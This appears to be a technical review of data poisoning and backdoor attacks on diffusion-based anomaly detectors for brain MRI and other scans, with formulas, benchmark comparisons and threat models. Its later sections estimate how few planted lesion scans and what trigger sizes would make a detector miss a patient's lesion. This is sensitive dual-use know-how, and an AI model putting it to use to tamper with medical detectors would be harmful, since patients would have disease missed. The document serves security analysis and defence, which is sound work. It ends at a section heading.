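# Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models in Medical Imaging

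## Background on diffusion models, data poisoning and backdoors

A diffusion model is a neural network that removes noise from images. It can generate a new image from pure noise or reconstruct an existing image from a partly noised copy. Researchers in medical imaging use reconstruction to look for disease. A model trained only on scans presumed healthy tends to reconstruct a patient's scan without the disease, so areas where the reconstruction differs from the original may show abnormal tissue. This is a form of unsupervised anomaly detection, because it does not require anyone to outline tumours or strokes in the training scans.

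Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted during training, that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on diffusion models for ordinary images and on other kinds of medical model, but as of December 2026 no one appears to have published an experiment that poisons or backdoors a diffusion-based medical anomaly detector.

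### One scan, and where someone could interfere

To detect anomalies in a slice from a patient's brain MRI, software first aligns the slice with a template, rescales its intensities and crops it. The detector then adds a chosen amount of random noise, which the diffusion model removes over many small steps. The result is a pseudo-healthy reconstruction, a version of the scan as it would look without disease. *Denoising Diffusion Models for Anomaly Localization in Medical Images* (Bercea, Cattin and colleagues, 2024) defines the anomaly map as the absolute difference at each pixel, a = |x_P − x̂_H|, where x_P is the patient's scan and x̂_H is the reconstruction. Pixels above a threshold in this map count as abnormal.

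An attacker could alter the training scans, the trained weights or the code that adds the noise long before a patient arrives, or alter the patient's scan between the scanner and the detector. An attacker could also shift the detector's threshold by tampering with any validation scans used to set it. For example, *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025), a benchmark of six detectors, set each threshold at the value that gave the best mean Dice score (overlap with an expert's outline, from 0 to 1) on validation scans.

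The training set is probably the hardest of these to guard. The same benchmark pooled several datasets to get about 461,000 slices, from 2,976 scans of one standard MRI contrast and 2,972 of another, all from healthy people. A developer using that much pooled data is unlikely to have looked at every image. Other training sets are much smaller. *Unsupervised Brain Anomaly Detection as a Bayesian Inverse Problem with Diffusion Prior* (Roy, Dorent and Burgos, 2026) trained its MRI model on slices from 234 healthy subjects, so a dozen subjects with altered scans would make up about 5% of the total.

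### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the formulation that Bercea and colleagues carry over to medical images. Noise enters an image x_0 over T steps, with a small variance β_t at each step. The steps collapse into one formula, which gives the noised image at any step t directly:

x_t = √ᾱ_t·x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise, and ᾱ_t is the product of (1−β_s) over all steps s up to t. The formula gives a weighted sum of image and noise. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and raised β from 0.0001 to 0.02. On that schedule, the weights at step 250 are about 0.72 for the image and 0.69 for the noise, and by step 1,000 the image's weight has fallen to about 0.006. An anomaly detector usually stops adding noise partway, at a step t*. Its noise level can be given as t* or as the value of ᾱ at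 that step, which is the squared weight of the patient's scan. Roy and colleagues count the choice of noise level among the heuristics that existing diffusion detectors rely on.

Training teaches the network, written ε_θ, to predict the noise in a noised image. The algorithm draws a training image, a random step t and fresh noise ε, mixes them by the formula above, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error:

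L = ‖ε − ε_θ(√ᾱ_t·x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε, t)‖²

The loss has no term for health or disease. This kind of detector learns what healthy anatomy looks like only from the training images x_0, so "healthy" means whatever the training set contains. An attacker can therefore change that definition by poisoning the training set.

To remove noise, the software first turns the network's prediction into an estimate of the clean image:

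x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t

It then goes one step down the noise scale, with z as fresh Gaussian noise:

x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1}·x̂_0 + √(1−ᾱ_{t−1}−σ_t²)·ε_θ(x_t, t) + σ_t·z

and repeats until no noise is left. The number σ_t controls how much randomness each step brings in. In the original scheme, known as DDPM after the title of Ho and colleagues' paper, σ_t is above zero, and two runs from the same noised scan give slightly different reconstructions. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that the same trained network also works with σ_t = 0. Their version, DDIM, is deterministic, and because it can skip steps it produced good samples 10 to 50 times faster. (Readers who go to that paper should know that its α_t is the ᾱ_t used here.)

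DDIM can also run in the opposite direction, encoding a scan into a noisy image without drawing random noise. *Diffusion Models for Medical Anomaly Detection* (2022) describes an early detector that uses this encoding. It was trained on both healthy and diseased subjects, and a separate classifier guided the denoising towards the healthy class. Because encoding and decoding are both deterministic, the same scan always gives the same anomaly map. If a detector adds random noise and then denoises with DDIM, its results still vary between runs because the starting noise varies.

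If someone adds a trigger pattern to a scan, the noising formula gives the pattern the same weight, √ᾱ_t, as the anatomy. At step 100 on Ho and colleagues' schedule, that weight is about 0.95. A noise level low enough to preserve a patient's anatomy therefore also preserves much of the trigger, though whether the network responds to what remains has to be tested. Switching samplers may not help the defender much either. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026), in its review of attacks on general image models, credits the VillanDiffusion attack framework with showing that backdoors stay stable across samplers and noise schedules.

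### Poisoning, backdoors and changes to a single scan

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines data poisoning as an attack by someone who controls a subset of the training data and can add to it or modify it. Poisoning can degrade a model's overall performance or change its output on a few chosen cases, and neither needs a trigger. Poisoning an anomaly detector could cause a general rise in false alarms, or make the detector miss one kind of lesion because the "healthy" training scans included examples of it.

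Training data can also be contaminated by accident. *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025), a review of eight years of work, reports that detection can degrade significantly when as little as 3% of the scans in a supposedly healthy training set are pathological. This is not direct evidence about attackers, who would choose their scans more carefully. But it does mean that a hospital with a degraded detector could not easily tell whether the cause was an attack or careless curation.

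Vassilev and colleagues identify BadNets (2017), an attack on image classifiers, as the first backdoor attack. The attackers added a small patch to some training images and relabeled them as a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. A diffusion model has no class label to change, so the attacker has to change what the denoising produces. The attacker's intended output is called the target. It can be one fixed picture or any image from a chosen class (*Diff-Cleanse*, 2024). In *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (2022), Chou, Chen and Ho trained a face generator that produced normal faces from ordinary noise but a picture of a cat when the noise contained a pair of eyeglasses.

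In an anomaly detector, the more worrying backdoor target is a faithful copy of the patient's scan, including the lesion. The difference between the scan and its reconstruction would then be close to zero, and the anomaly map would be empty. An unrelated target image, such as a cat, is less worrying because it would not fool a radiologist.

An attacker can also mislead a detector without changing the model, by making small, calculated alterations to one patient's scan at test time. Vassilev and colleagues call this evasion, and Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025) also treat it separately from backdoors in *Responsible Diffusion*, their survey of threats to diffusion models. An evasion attack needs no access to training and ends when the altered scan is discarded, whereas a poisoned model stays poisoned until someone retrains, repairs or replaces it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors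 are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data, because the trigger has to be in both. A hospital that protects its scans in transit therefore also makes most triggers harder to deliver.

A clean-label attack is a poisoning attack in which every altered example keeps a correct label. In a training set of only healthy scans, a scan's only label is its inclusion in the set, so a healthy person's scan with a faint added pattern would still be correctly labeled. A radiologist checking the set for disease would have no reason to remove it.

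### Measuring an attack

Clean performance is how well the attacked model works on inputs without the trigger, and attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's intended result. The two should be reported together, because a model that performed badly on clean inputs would probably fail its first acceptance test. *Secure yet fragile*, a study of medical models that combine images and text, reports accuracy on clean test images alongside attack success rate, and treats high clean accuracy as a sign of stealth.

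For generators, Chou and colleagues measured clean performance by image quality and the backdoor's success by the mean squared error between the output and the target picture. Neither measure suits an anomaly detector well. The obvious measure of a detector's clean performance is the Dice score on scans that contain lesions but no trigger, and an attack success rate would need a rule for when a lesion counts as hidden.

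The poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered or added, but it can be measured in different ways. *GoodDiffusion* (2026) defines it as a weight π in the training loss, which is (1−π) times the loss on clean data plus π times the loss on poisoned data. Its poisoned set is a full-size copy of the clean one, so at π = 0.1 half of the distinct examples carry the trigger but get only a tenth of the weight in the loss. In medical imaging, the rate also depends on whether scans or slices are counted, since a scan contains many slices. Altering one slice in each of 60 scans would affect about 1% of the scans in the brain benchmark above but only about 0.013% of its slices.

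The number of poisoned samples may matter more than their share of the training data. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, drew on 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough, whatever the size of the training set. Their analysis covers image classifiers, language models and reinforcement learning, but not diffusion models. The finding also cannot hold for every kind of poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues note that degrading a whole model by flipping labels may require altering a large percentage of the data. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that a large dataset removes the danger.

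### Three attackers

Someone who contributes training scans controls only some of the images. Abtahi and colleagues list radiology technicians, data analysts and research coordinators as examples, since their jobs already give them access to data collection. This access is enough for plain poisoning. A backdoor also requires someone to get the trigger into the patient's scan, and Abtahi and colleagues assume that their insider cannot access the systems that run the model. The contributor would need further access, for instance to the hospital's image archive, or a trigger that some scans already contain. Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical pneumonia detector that misses disease in particular demographic groups, so the patient's own characteristics act as the trigger.

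Data contributors also cannot change the training loss, so the published attacks are limited evidence of what they could do. Chou and colleagues changed the loss and the noising process as well as the data. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack closer to a contributor's position. One version only contaminates the data with which a victim fine-tunes a clean model, though it still relies on a trigger in the input image.

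A publisher of a pretrained model has far more power over training, because it can choose the data, the loss and the final weights. Chou and colleagues describe a user who downloads a model, checks that its images are as good as advertised, and then trusts it. The publisher may not need to train the model to plant a backdoor. *Backdoor Sentinel* describes EvilEdit, an attack that backdoors a text-to-image model by directly editing a small number of parameters. Li and colleagues cite the discovery of more than 100 malicious models on the repository Hugging Face as evidence that this route is a real threat. The discovery shows that people upload malicious models, but it does not show that backdoored diffusion models are in clinical use.

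The publisher has no control over the patient's scan. To activate an image trigger, the publisher needs an accomplice or an intrusion at the hospital, or a trigger pattern that already occurs in scans. A trigger in the starting noise, like the eyeglasses, is even harder to deliver because the detector's own software samples the noise, so the publisher would also have to supply or alter that software.

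The last attacker is a member of a federated learning network, in which several institutions train one shared model without pooling their scans. Each institution trains a copy on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a server, which combines them. A malicious member can tamper with the update it sends or corrupt its local scans. In *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, one participant added noise to its training images. Several members can also collude. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023) describes attacks that split a trigger into pieces, have a different member train each piece into the model, and join the pieces when the model is in use.

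A weakness of this route is that most federated backdoors fade if the compromised members stop taking part regularly, as Vassilev and colleagues report. However, this attacker may be able to activate the backdoor more easily than the other two. A hospital in the network scans patients and presumably runs the finished detector, so a malicious insider there could add the trigger to local scans. To affect a patient at another member hospital, the attacker would need access to that hospital's systems or a trigger that the patient's scan already contains.

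## How diffusion models find abnormalities in scans, and how well

Whichever route an attacker takes, the harm to a patient depends on how the detector marks pixels in a scan as abnormal. Most diffusion detectors do this in the same few steps. They differ mainly in how they deal with the loss of healthy detail, which the noise removes from the reconstruction along with the lesion.

### From healthy scans to an anomaly map

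As the previous section described, the software adds noise to the patient's scan up to step t*, the model reconstructs the scan, and every pixel where the reconstruction differs from the original by more than a threshold counts as abnormal. Detectors commonly smooth the map of these differences, called the anomaly map, before applying the threshold, because isolated differences are usually reconstruction errors.

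In *Guided Reconstruction with Conditioned Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Behrendt, Maack and colleagues (2023) trained each model on 358 scans from IXI, a public set of 560 brain MRI scans of healthy people. They halved the resolution to reduce computation, so each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) was 2 mm across. At test time, they either noised each slice to step 500 of 1,000, or noised it to steps 250, 500 and 750 and averaged the three reconstructions. Their network estimates the clean image in a single pass, without the usual step-by-step denoising, because it only has to reconstruct an existing scan.

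They then smoothed the map with a median filter 5 voxels wide and trimmed the edge of the brain, where reconstructions are often poor. After applying the threshold, they deleted any marked region smaller than 7 voxels, which is 56 cubic millimetres at 2 mm resolution. A lesion smaller than that disappears from the result even if the model has removed it perfectly from the reconstruction. An attacker could therefore hide a lesion by weakening its trace in the anomaly map until the filter or the threshold removed it, without having to empty the map.

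### Too little noise or too much

With too little noise, the lesion is still recoverable from the noised scan, and a good denoiser restores it along with everything else, so the anomaly map misses it. With too much noise, the model has to fill in the anatomy from what it learned in training. It then reconstructs the ventricles and folds of a plausible healthy brain, which may differ from the patient's, and the anomaly map may falsely mark those differences as abnormalities.

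The noising formula shows why lesion size matters. Suppose a lesion covers n pixels and is brighter by δ than the healthy tissue that should be there. In the noised scan the difference shrinks to √ᾱ·δ, against noise with a standard deviation of √(1−ᾱ). Averaging over the n pixels reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so the lesion stands out from the noise by

d = δ·√n·√(ᾱ/(1−ᾱ))

standard deviations. Take intensities that run from −1 to 1, a lesion with δ = 0.5, and the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues. At step 250, a lesion of 9 pixels has d ≈ 1.6 and is close to invisible, while one of 100 pixels has d ≈ 5.2 and is still obvious. The larger lesion does not fall to d ≈ 1.5 until about step 500, where the weight on the patient's own anatomy is only 0.28. This is a simplification, since a real network also draws on what it knows of healthy brains. But it agrees with practical experience.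 Lawry Aguila, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional diffusion models for guided anomaly detection in brain images*, report that it is hard to find a noise level that removes large anomalies and keeps the distinctive features of healthy tissue.

Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Synomaly Noise and Multi-Stage Diffusion*, describe the same trade-off in terms of precision (the share of marked pixels that are truly abnormal) and recall (the share of abnormal pixels that the detector marks). Adding more noise steps lowers precision and raises recall. The best number of steps also depends on the type of scan. In their tests, an ordinary diffusion model worked best with 300 steps on brain MRI and liver CT, but with 800 on carotid artery ultrasound, where the plaques are large and distinct.

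The kind of noise may also matter. Several detectors replace Gaussian noise with simplex noise, a smooth random pattern. Averaging over neighbouring pixels does not cancel simplex noise as easily as Gaussian noise, which could explain why it helps with large lesions. In tests by Roy and colleagues, switching an early detector called AnoDDPM from Gaussian to simplex noise raised its Dice score on large brain tumours from 0.367 to 0.631. Bi and colleagues found no gain on brain tumours, with both kinds of noise scoring 0.613. They had searched for the best number of steps for each kind separately, whereas Roy and colleagues tuned their settings only on healthy scans. Some of the advantage of simplex noise may therefore come from the choice of noise level.

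A model can also miss lesions because it reconstructs scans too accurately. Behrendt and colleagues compared an ordinary diffusion model with a denoising autoencoder, a simpler network that removes one dose of noise in one pass. The autoencoder reproduced healthy scans more accurately, with a mean error of 0.008 against the diffusion model's 0.014. But it was worse at finding multiple sclerosis lesions, with a Dice score of 0.076 against 0.097, because it reproduced those more accurately too. *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* calls this the reconstruction paradox. It matters for security because a backdoor that made the model copy the patient's scan would produce the same symptom as this ordinary failure.

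### Keeping healthy tissue unchanged

Many detectors from 2022 to 2024 change only the suspicious regions of a scan, or restore some of the information that the noise destroyed.

Pinaya, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Unsupervised Brain Anomaly Detection and Segmentation with Diffusion Models*, ran the diffusion model on a compressed version of the scan, called its latent representation, which a separate autoencoder produces and later decodes. To locate suspicious regions, their method measures how far each denoising step departs from one that would remove only the added noise. The departure is small in healthy tissue, but over a lesion the model also removes part of the image itself. The method averages this departure over steps 400 to 600 and masks any position where the average exceeds the 97.5th percentile for healthy validation scans. Starting from step 500, the model then fills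 in the masked regions, while the method keeps the original values elsewhere.

Compression made the method fast. The quickest version processed 100 CT slices in 12 seconds, while an ensemble of transformers, the leading approach at the time, took 4,907 seconds. Accuracy was mixed. On brain tumours, the full method had a Dice score of 0.398, against 0.537 for the transformers. A simpler version, which used the mask only to clean up the anomaly map, scored 0.469, so protecting healthy tissue during reconstruction evidently does not always help.

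Behrendt, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2023), in *Patched Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI*, add noise to one square patch of a slice at a time. The network reconstructs each patch using the noise-free surroundings as a guide, and the software stitches the reconstructed patches together. On 1,151 scans from BraTS, a public collection of brain tumour MRI with expert outlines, the method's Dice score was 0.490, compared with 0.407 for an ordinary diffusion model and 0.371 for the denoising autoencoder. On scans from 20 patients with multiple sclerosis, it scored 0.104, which is still very low, compared with 0.064 for the ordinary diffusion model. Performance on the tumours peaked at step 400. One weakness is that a lesion larger than the patch stays partly visible in the surroundings and can influence the reconstruction.

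The conditioned model in *Guided Reconstruction*, from the same group, addresses a different cause of false alarms. Brightness and contrast vary between scanners, and the added noise destroys much of the information about them. An encoder therefore summarises the scan, before noise is added, in 128 numbers that scale and shift the features inside the denoising network. A summary this short is meant to carry the general brightness of a region but too little detail to redraw a lesion. The model's Dice scores were higher than an ordinary diffusion model's on tumours (0.563 against 0.503) and strokes (0.242 against 0.202), but slightly lower (0.116 against 0.121) on white matter hyperintensities, small bright spots common in older people.

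In this design, the encoder receives the scan without added noise, so a trigger pattern in the scan would reach it at full strength whatever the value of t*. This could be a drawback for a defender, and the benchmarks do not measure it.

Bercea and colleagues describe two detectors that use a provisional anomaly map to avoid altering healthy tissue. AutoDDPM masks the regions most likely to be abnormal and replaces them with pseudo-healthy tissue, keeping the original scan elsewhere, then noises and denoises the combined image so that the parts fit together. THOR computes anomaly maps during denoising and uses them to keep the reconstruction close to the patient's scan. Both depend on an accurate provisional map. If a lesion is missing from the map, they treat the lesion as healthy tissue and may reproduce it in the reconstruction.

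### Using information about disease

The noise does not have to hide the lesion if something else steers the model away from it. *Diffusion Models for Medical Anomaly Detection*, the early detector described in the previous section, uses a classifier for this. Bercea and colleagues give the general formula, in which the software replaces the network's noise prediction at every step with

ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t) − s·√(1−ᾱ_t)·∇ log C(healthy | x_t, t)

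Here C is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the noised image x_t is healthy. The gradient ∇ gives the change to the image that would raise this probability fastest, and s sets how strongly to push in that direction. A developer can therefore use less noise and more guidance. However, the classifier must be trained on scans that are each labelled healthy or diseased. Behrendt and colleagues object that this contradicts the unsupervised setting, and Bercea and colleagues classify such methods as weakly supervised. They also point out that the output is only as good as the classifier, and that the method's behaviour on diseases outside its training data is undefined.

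Synthetic lesions avoid the need for diseased training scans. Bi and colleagues make blobs by blurring and thresholding random noise, make them brighter or darker than their surroundings, and add them to healthy training slices together with ordinary noise. The network learns to remove both the blobs and the noise. At test time the software adds only ordinary noise, which makes a real lesion resemble the blobs. The network can then erase the lesion at a lower noise level, about 150 steps for brain MRI.

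The software repeats this process up to five times. After each pass it restores the original pixels outside the suspected lesion so that healthy tissue does not degrade. In the brain scans that needed all five passes, recall rose from 0.52 to 0.74 and precision fell from 0.84 to 0.79. Across all the brain scans, repetition barely changed the Dice score, which was 0.738 after one pass and 0.739 after the full procedure. An ordinary diffusion model scored 0.613, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the synthetic lesions. Repetition helped more on carotid ultrasound, where the score rose from 0.688 to 0.731.

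The training uses no real lesions, but it does rely on knowledge of disease. The developers sized the blobs to suit each task and made them bright for brain tumours and dark for liver tumours. Bi and colleagues say that the method works less well on abnormalities that differ from healthy tissue in shape rather than brightness. Bercea and colleagues class training on synthetic anomalies as self-supervised, and warn that it may fail on rare diseases that don't look like them.

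Lawry Aguila and colleagues made synthetic lesions from expert outlines of real strokes in 590 patients, taken from a public dataset called ATLAS. They deformed the outlines with equations for fluid flow and diffusion, then inserted the results into healthy scans from five other datasets. Their model learned to reconstruct the original healthy scan, guided by the altered one. On real strokes, its Dice score was 14.7% higher than the next best method's 0.271, or about 0.31. They describe the approach as weakly supervised. It depends on the expert outlines, so an attacker could tamper with those files too.

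### Health records and an explicit mask

Unusual anatomy can look like an abnormality in a scan, and a patient's records may help to tell the two apart. In *Harnessing EHRs for Diffusion-based Anomaly Detection on Chest X-rays*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) built Diff3M, a detector that takes in sex, age and the direction of the X-ray beam, and in one version also body mass index, blood pressure, height and weight. The model weights each item by its similarity to the image and uses the weighted sum to guide the denoising. It also hides pixels in a checkerboard pattern to make the network rely more on this guidance.

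Diff3M gives one score for the whole image, so Kim and colleagues report the AUROC instead of a Dice score. The AUROC is the probability that a random abnormal image scores higher than a random normal one, and 0.5 is chance level. They trained on 16,969 normal X-rays from the CheXpert dataset and 29,310 from MIMIC. The AUROC was 0.664 on CheXpert and 0.617 on MIMIC, compared with 0.500 and 0.562 for an ordinary diffusion model. On MIMIC, adding the body measurements and blood pressure to the basic demographic details raised the AUROC only from 0.610 to 0.617. The gain from health records is small so far, and the records are another input that a defender would have to protect.

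In September 2026, Roy and colleagues removed the fixed noise level altogether. Their method treats the patient's scan y as the product of two unknowns, a healthy image x_0 and a mask m, and estimates both at once:

p(x_0, m | y) ∝ p(y | x_0, m)·p(x_0)·p(m)

The trained diffusion model supplies p(x_0), the plausibility of the healthy image. The term p(m) favours masks in which neighbouring pixels have similar values. The remaining term, p(y | x_0, m), sets how closely the scan and the healthy image should agree. It is a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of r/m at each pixel, so the healthy image has to stay within about r of the scan where m is near 1 but can differ almost freely where m is near 0. The formula also penalises low values of m, which prevents the method from marking the whole brain as abnormal.

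The software begins with very strong noise and reduces it over 150 stages, making 75 small updates to the image and the mask at each stage. It then uses the mask as the anomaly map, without any subtraction. When Roy and colleagues left the mask out, the method reconstructed the tumours along with everything else, and the Dice score fell to zero. The developer still has to set a constant that ties r to the noise level, using healthy validation scans.

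### How well they work

Five of these papers report Dice scores on tumour images from BraTS. FLAIR and T2 are types of MRI contrast.

| Detector | Healthy training data | Contrast | Dice score | Ordinary diffusion model in the same paper | Basis for the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinaya and colleagues, latent | 15,000 people | FLAIR | 0.398 | – | Best result on the test images |
| Behrendt and colleagues, patches | 358 scans | T2 | 0.490 | 0.407 | Best result on 100 other tumour scans |
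| Behrendt and colleagues, conditioning | 358 scans | T2 | 0.563 | 0.503 | Best result on the test images |
| Bi and colleagues, synthetic lesions | 3,743 slices | FLAIR | 0.739 | 0.613 | Best result in a search over settings |
| Roy and colleagues, explicit mask | 234 people | FLAIR, large tumours | 0.723 | 0.631 (simplex noise) | Best result on the test images |

The tests behind the table differ too much for its scores to show steady progress. The neuroimaging review lists one recent detector whose Dice score on BraTS ranged from 0.697 to 0.851 depending on the MRI contrast alone.

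The threshold matters just as much, as the two papers by the Behrendt group show. Both include a baseline that uses no model and marks the brightest pixels. Its Dice score on tumours was 0.197 in the paper on patches and 0.303 in the paper on conditioning, but its average precision, which covers all possible thresholds, was 20.27% in both. Similarly, the ordinary diffusion model with a single noise level had a Dice score of 0.407 in the first paper and 0.494 in the second, while its average precision barely changed, from 49.8% to 50.0%. The thresholds were probably chosen on separate scans in the first paper and on the test scans in the second. The gap of about 0.09 between the diffusion model's Dice scores is larger than the 0.06 that conditioning added. A hospital cannot choose its threshold using the answers for the scans it needs to read, so it should expect results closer to the lower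 figures.

The review covers 33 studies up to December 2025, 11 of which used diffusion models. Ten of the 28 studies that reported Dice scores chose the threshold afterwards to give the best result. With thresholds fixed in advance, scores ranged from 0.301 to 0.770 on brain tumours and from 0.148 to 0.331 on strokes. The top tumour score did not come from a diffusion model, and its dataset has only 22 patients. For multiple sclerosis, several studies scored below 0.30 however the threshold was chosen, and the lowest score was 0.055. The review found that diffusion models did not consistently outperform older types of generative model, but that the studies differ too much for a firm ranking. Supervised models, which learn from expert outlines, now routinely score above 0.90 on BraTS.

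In Roy and colleagues' 2026 comparison, their own method was the best of the diffusion methods, but IterMask², a detector that uses synthetic anomalies, beat it on large tumours with a score of 0.787. On medium-sized tumours, even the denoising autoencoder did better, at 0.669 against 0.638. On PET scans with simulated signs of Alzheimer's disease, Roy and colleagues' method scored 0.657, ahead of IterMask² at 0.401 and AutoDDPM at only 0.098. A method's performance on one disease and one type of scan is evidently a poor guide to its performance on another.

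The gap between unsupervised and supervised detectors also depends on the task. Bi and colleagues trained a supervised network on half of the diseased images in each dataset. On liver tumours it scored 0.849, against 0.577 for their own unsupervised method, but on carotid plaques the gap was much smaller, at 0.797 against 0.731. The ultrasound dataset included only 13 patients with plaques, so the supervised network had little to learn from. Unsupervised detection may be most useful when healthy scans are plentiful and diseased ones are scarce. Even so, the review concludes that the evidence is insufficient to support independent or routine clinical use.

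These error rates make attacks harder to notice. When a detector normally overlaps with only a tenth of the tissue affected by multiple sclerosis, a poor result on one patient is no sign of an attack. The Dice score also does not show whether a detector missed some lesions entirely or found them all but outlined them badly. None of the 33 studies reported results for individual lesions, so defenders have no published baseline for telling when a detector has begun to miss whole lesions.

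### What the benchmarks take for granted

Even the strictest of these methods depends on each training scan being labelled healthy, and the papers interpret that label loosely. Pinaya and colleagues selected the 15,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, who had the lowest volume of lesions, though not necessarily none. Diff3M counts an X-ray as normal if its label is "No Finding". Bi and colleagues took their healthy brain slices from BraTS, in which every patient has a tumour. A slice with no marked tumour can still contain tissue that a tumour elsewhere has pushed out of place, and Bercea and colleagues note that annotators often leave such changes unmarked.

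Bi and colleagues are not unusual in this. In a third of the studies in the neuroimaging review, the healthy training images came from the same dataset as the diseased test images. The review also found that researchers inconsistently reported how they screened healthy scans or checked for contamination. Even accidental contamination can degrade a detector, as the previous section noted, so this is a gap in the evidence even when there is no attack.

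Several of the diffusion detectors in the review were trained on IXI, so a deliberately corrupted copy of that dataset could affect them all. Tampering with validation scans could also weaken detection in one part of the image. Pinaya and colleagues used healthy validation scans to set a separate threshold for each position, rather than one overall, so lesions planted at one position in enough of those scans would make the detector less sensitive there. The benchmark scores come from detectors built with data that their developers had no reason to distrust.

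## What the mathematics predicts for a poisoned anomaly detector

If a few scans in the "healthy" training set contain a lesion, a diffusion detector may stop flagging that lesion in patients. The training loss is enough to estimate how few scans this takes and how much noise would prevent it. The calculations here describe an idealised model that has minimised its loss perfectly. Real networks differ in several ways, some of which help the attacker.

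### The ideal denoiser

For a finite set of training scans, the denoiser with the smallest possible squared error has an exact formula. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, and Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, both start from it. Given a noised scan x_t, it returns a weighted average of all the training scans x_i:

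x̂_0 = Σ_i w_i·x_i, with w_i ∝ exp(−‖x_t − √ᾱ·x_i‖² / (2(1−ᾱ)))

The weights add up to 1. Each one is the probability that x_t is a noised copy of that training scan, assuming all the scans were equally likely beforehand. Because of the exponential, a scan that fits slightly better than the others can receive nearly all the weight.

The ideal denoiser outputs a weighted average of the training scans, so if none of them contains a lesion, it removes every lesion at every noise level. If some training scans contain the patient's lesion, it can copy the lesion instead. Denoising step by step reinforces this. Kamb and Ganguli describe a feedback loop in which the image moves towards the training image with the most weight, which increases that weight, until the image settles on a single training example.

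### A planted lesion at two noise levels

Take a lesion that covers 100 pixels at a brightness of 0.9, where healthy tissue would be 0.4. Suppose that 0.1% of the training scans contain that same lesion in the same place, and that all the training scans otherwise fit the patient equally well. Only the lesion's pixels then affect the weights. The log-likelihood ratio measures how much better the scans with the lesion explain the noised scan than the healthy ones do. Its expected value is

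n·ᾱ·Δ² / (2(1−ᾱ))

where n is the number of pixels and Δ is the difference in brightness, here 0.5. This equals d²/2, where d is the previous section's measure of how far a lesion stands out from the noise. The lesion's rarity in the training set counts against it, by log(0.999/0.001) ≈ 6.9.

At ᾱ = 0.5, about step 259 on Ho and colleagues' schedule, the ratio is 12.5. Subtracting 6.9 leaves log-odds of 5.6, or odds of about 270 to 1, so the lesion gets about 99.6% of the weight. The anomaly map over the lesion then falls from 0.5 to about 0.002. At ᾱ = 0.1, about step 475, the ratio is 1.4, so the lesion gets about 0.4% of the weight and the detector still flags it.

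The two outcomes are equally likely at ᾱ ≈ 0.36, about step 317. Planting more scans moves this point slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of the poison rate. At ᾱ = 0.1, the lesion would have to be in about 20% of the training scans to get half the weight. In this calculation, adding more noise therefore protects strongly against the poisoning, but it also causes the false alarms described in the previous section.

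These figures use the expected ratio, but the ratio varies with the random noise. Its standard deviation is d, which is 5 at ᾱ = 0.5, so in about 13% of noise draws the healthy scans get more weight than the planted ones. Averaged over many draws, the anomaly map over the lesion is about 0.07, well above 0.002 but perhaps still below the detector's threshold. If run repeatedly on the same scan, the detector would flag the lesion in some runs and miss it in others.

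Real networks may also switch less cleanly between copying a lesion and removing it. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024) reports experiments that noised and then denoised ordinary photographs. At intermediate noise levels, the class of the image changed suddenly, but some low-level features of the original remained. Similarly, a lesion might no longer be recognisable but leave some of its texture behind.

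### How much of a trigger survives

The same measure, d, applies to a trigger in the patient's scan, with the trigger's amplitude in place of the lesion's difference in brightness. For a trigger of 400 pixels and an amplitude of 0.1, d is 2.0 at ᾱ = 0.5 and 0.67 at ᾱ = 0.1. Even a test designed around the exact pattern, with equal false-positive and false-negative rates, would be wrong about 16% of the time at ᾱ = 0.5 and 37% at ᾱ = 0.1. No network could do better from one noised scan. Larger triggers survive the noise better, as Li and colleagues found in experiments on photographs.

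A faint trigger may survive and still make a poor backdoor, because the planted scans can dominate even when the trigger is absent. Suppose the attacker wants the detector to miss the lesion only when the trigger is present, and plants scans containing both. At ᾱ = 0.5, the trigger adds d²/2 = 2.0 to the log-likelihood ratio in favour of the planted scans if the patient's scan contains it, and subtracts 2.0 if not. With the trigger, the total is 12.5 + 2.0 − 6.9 = 7.6, which gives the planted scans 99.95% of the weight. Without it, the total is 12.5 − 2.0 − 6.9 = 3.6, which still gives them 97%.

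The ideal denoiser copies the lesion with or without the trigger, so a hospital could discover the problem by testing the detector on ordinary scans with that lesion. The trigger would have to reach a d of about 3.3 before it determined whether the denoiser copied the lesion. An attacker who controls the training loss has more freedom, because the ideal denoiser's output is a weighted average of training images only under the standard loss.

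### Missed lesions, false lesions and general degradation

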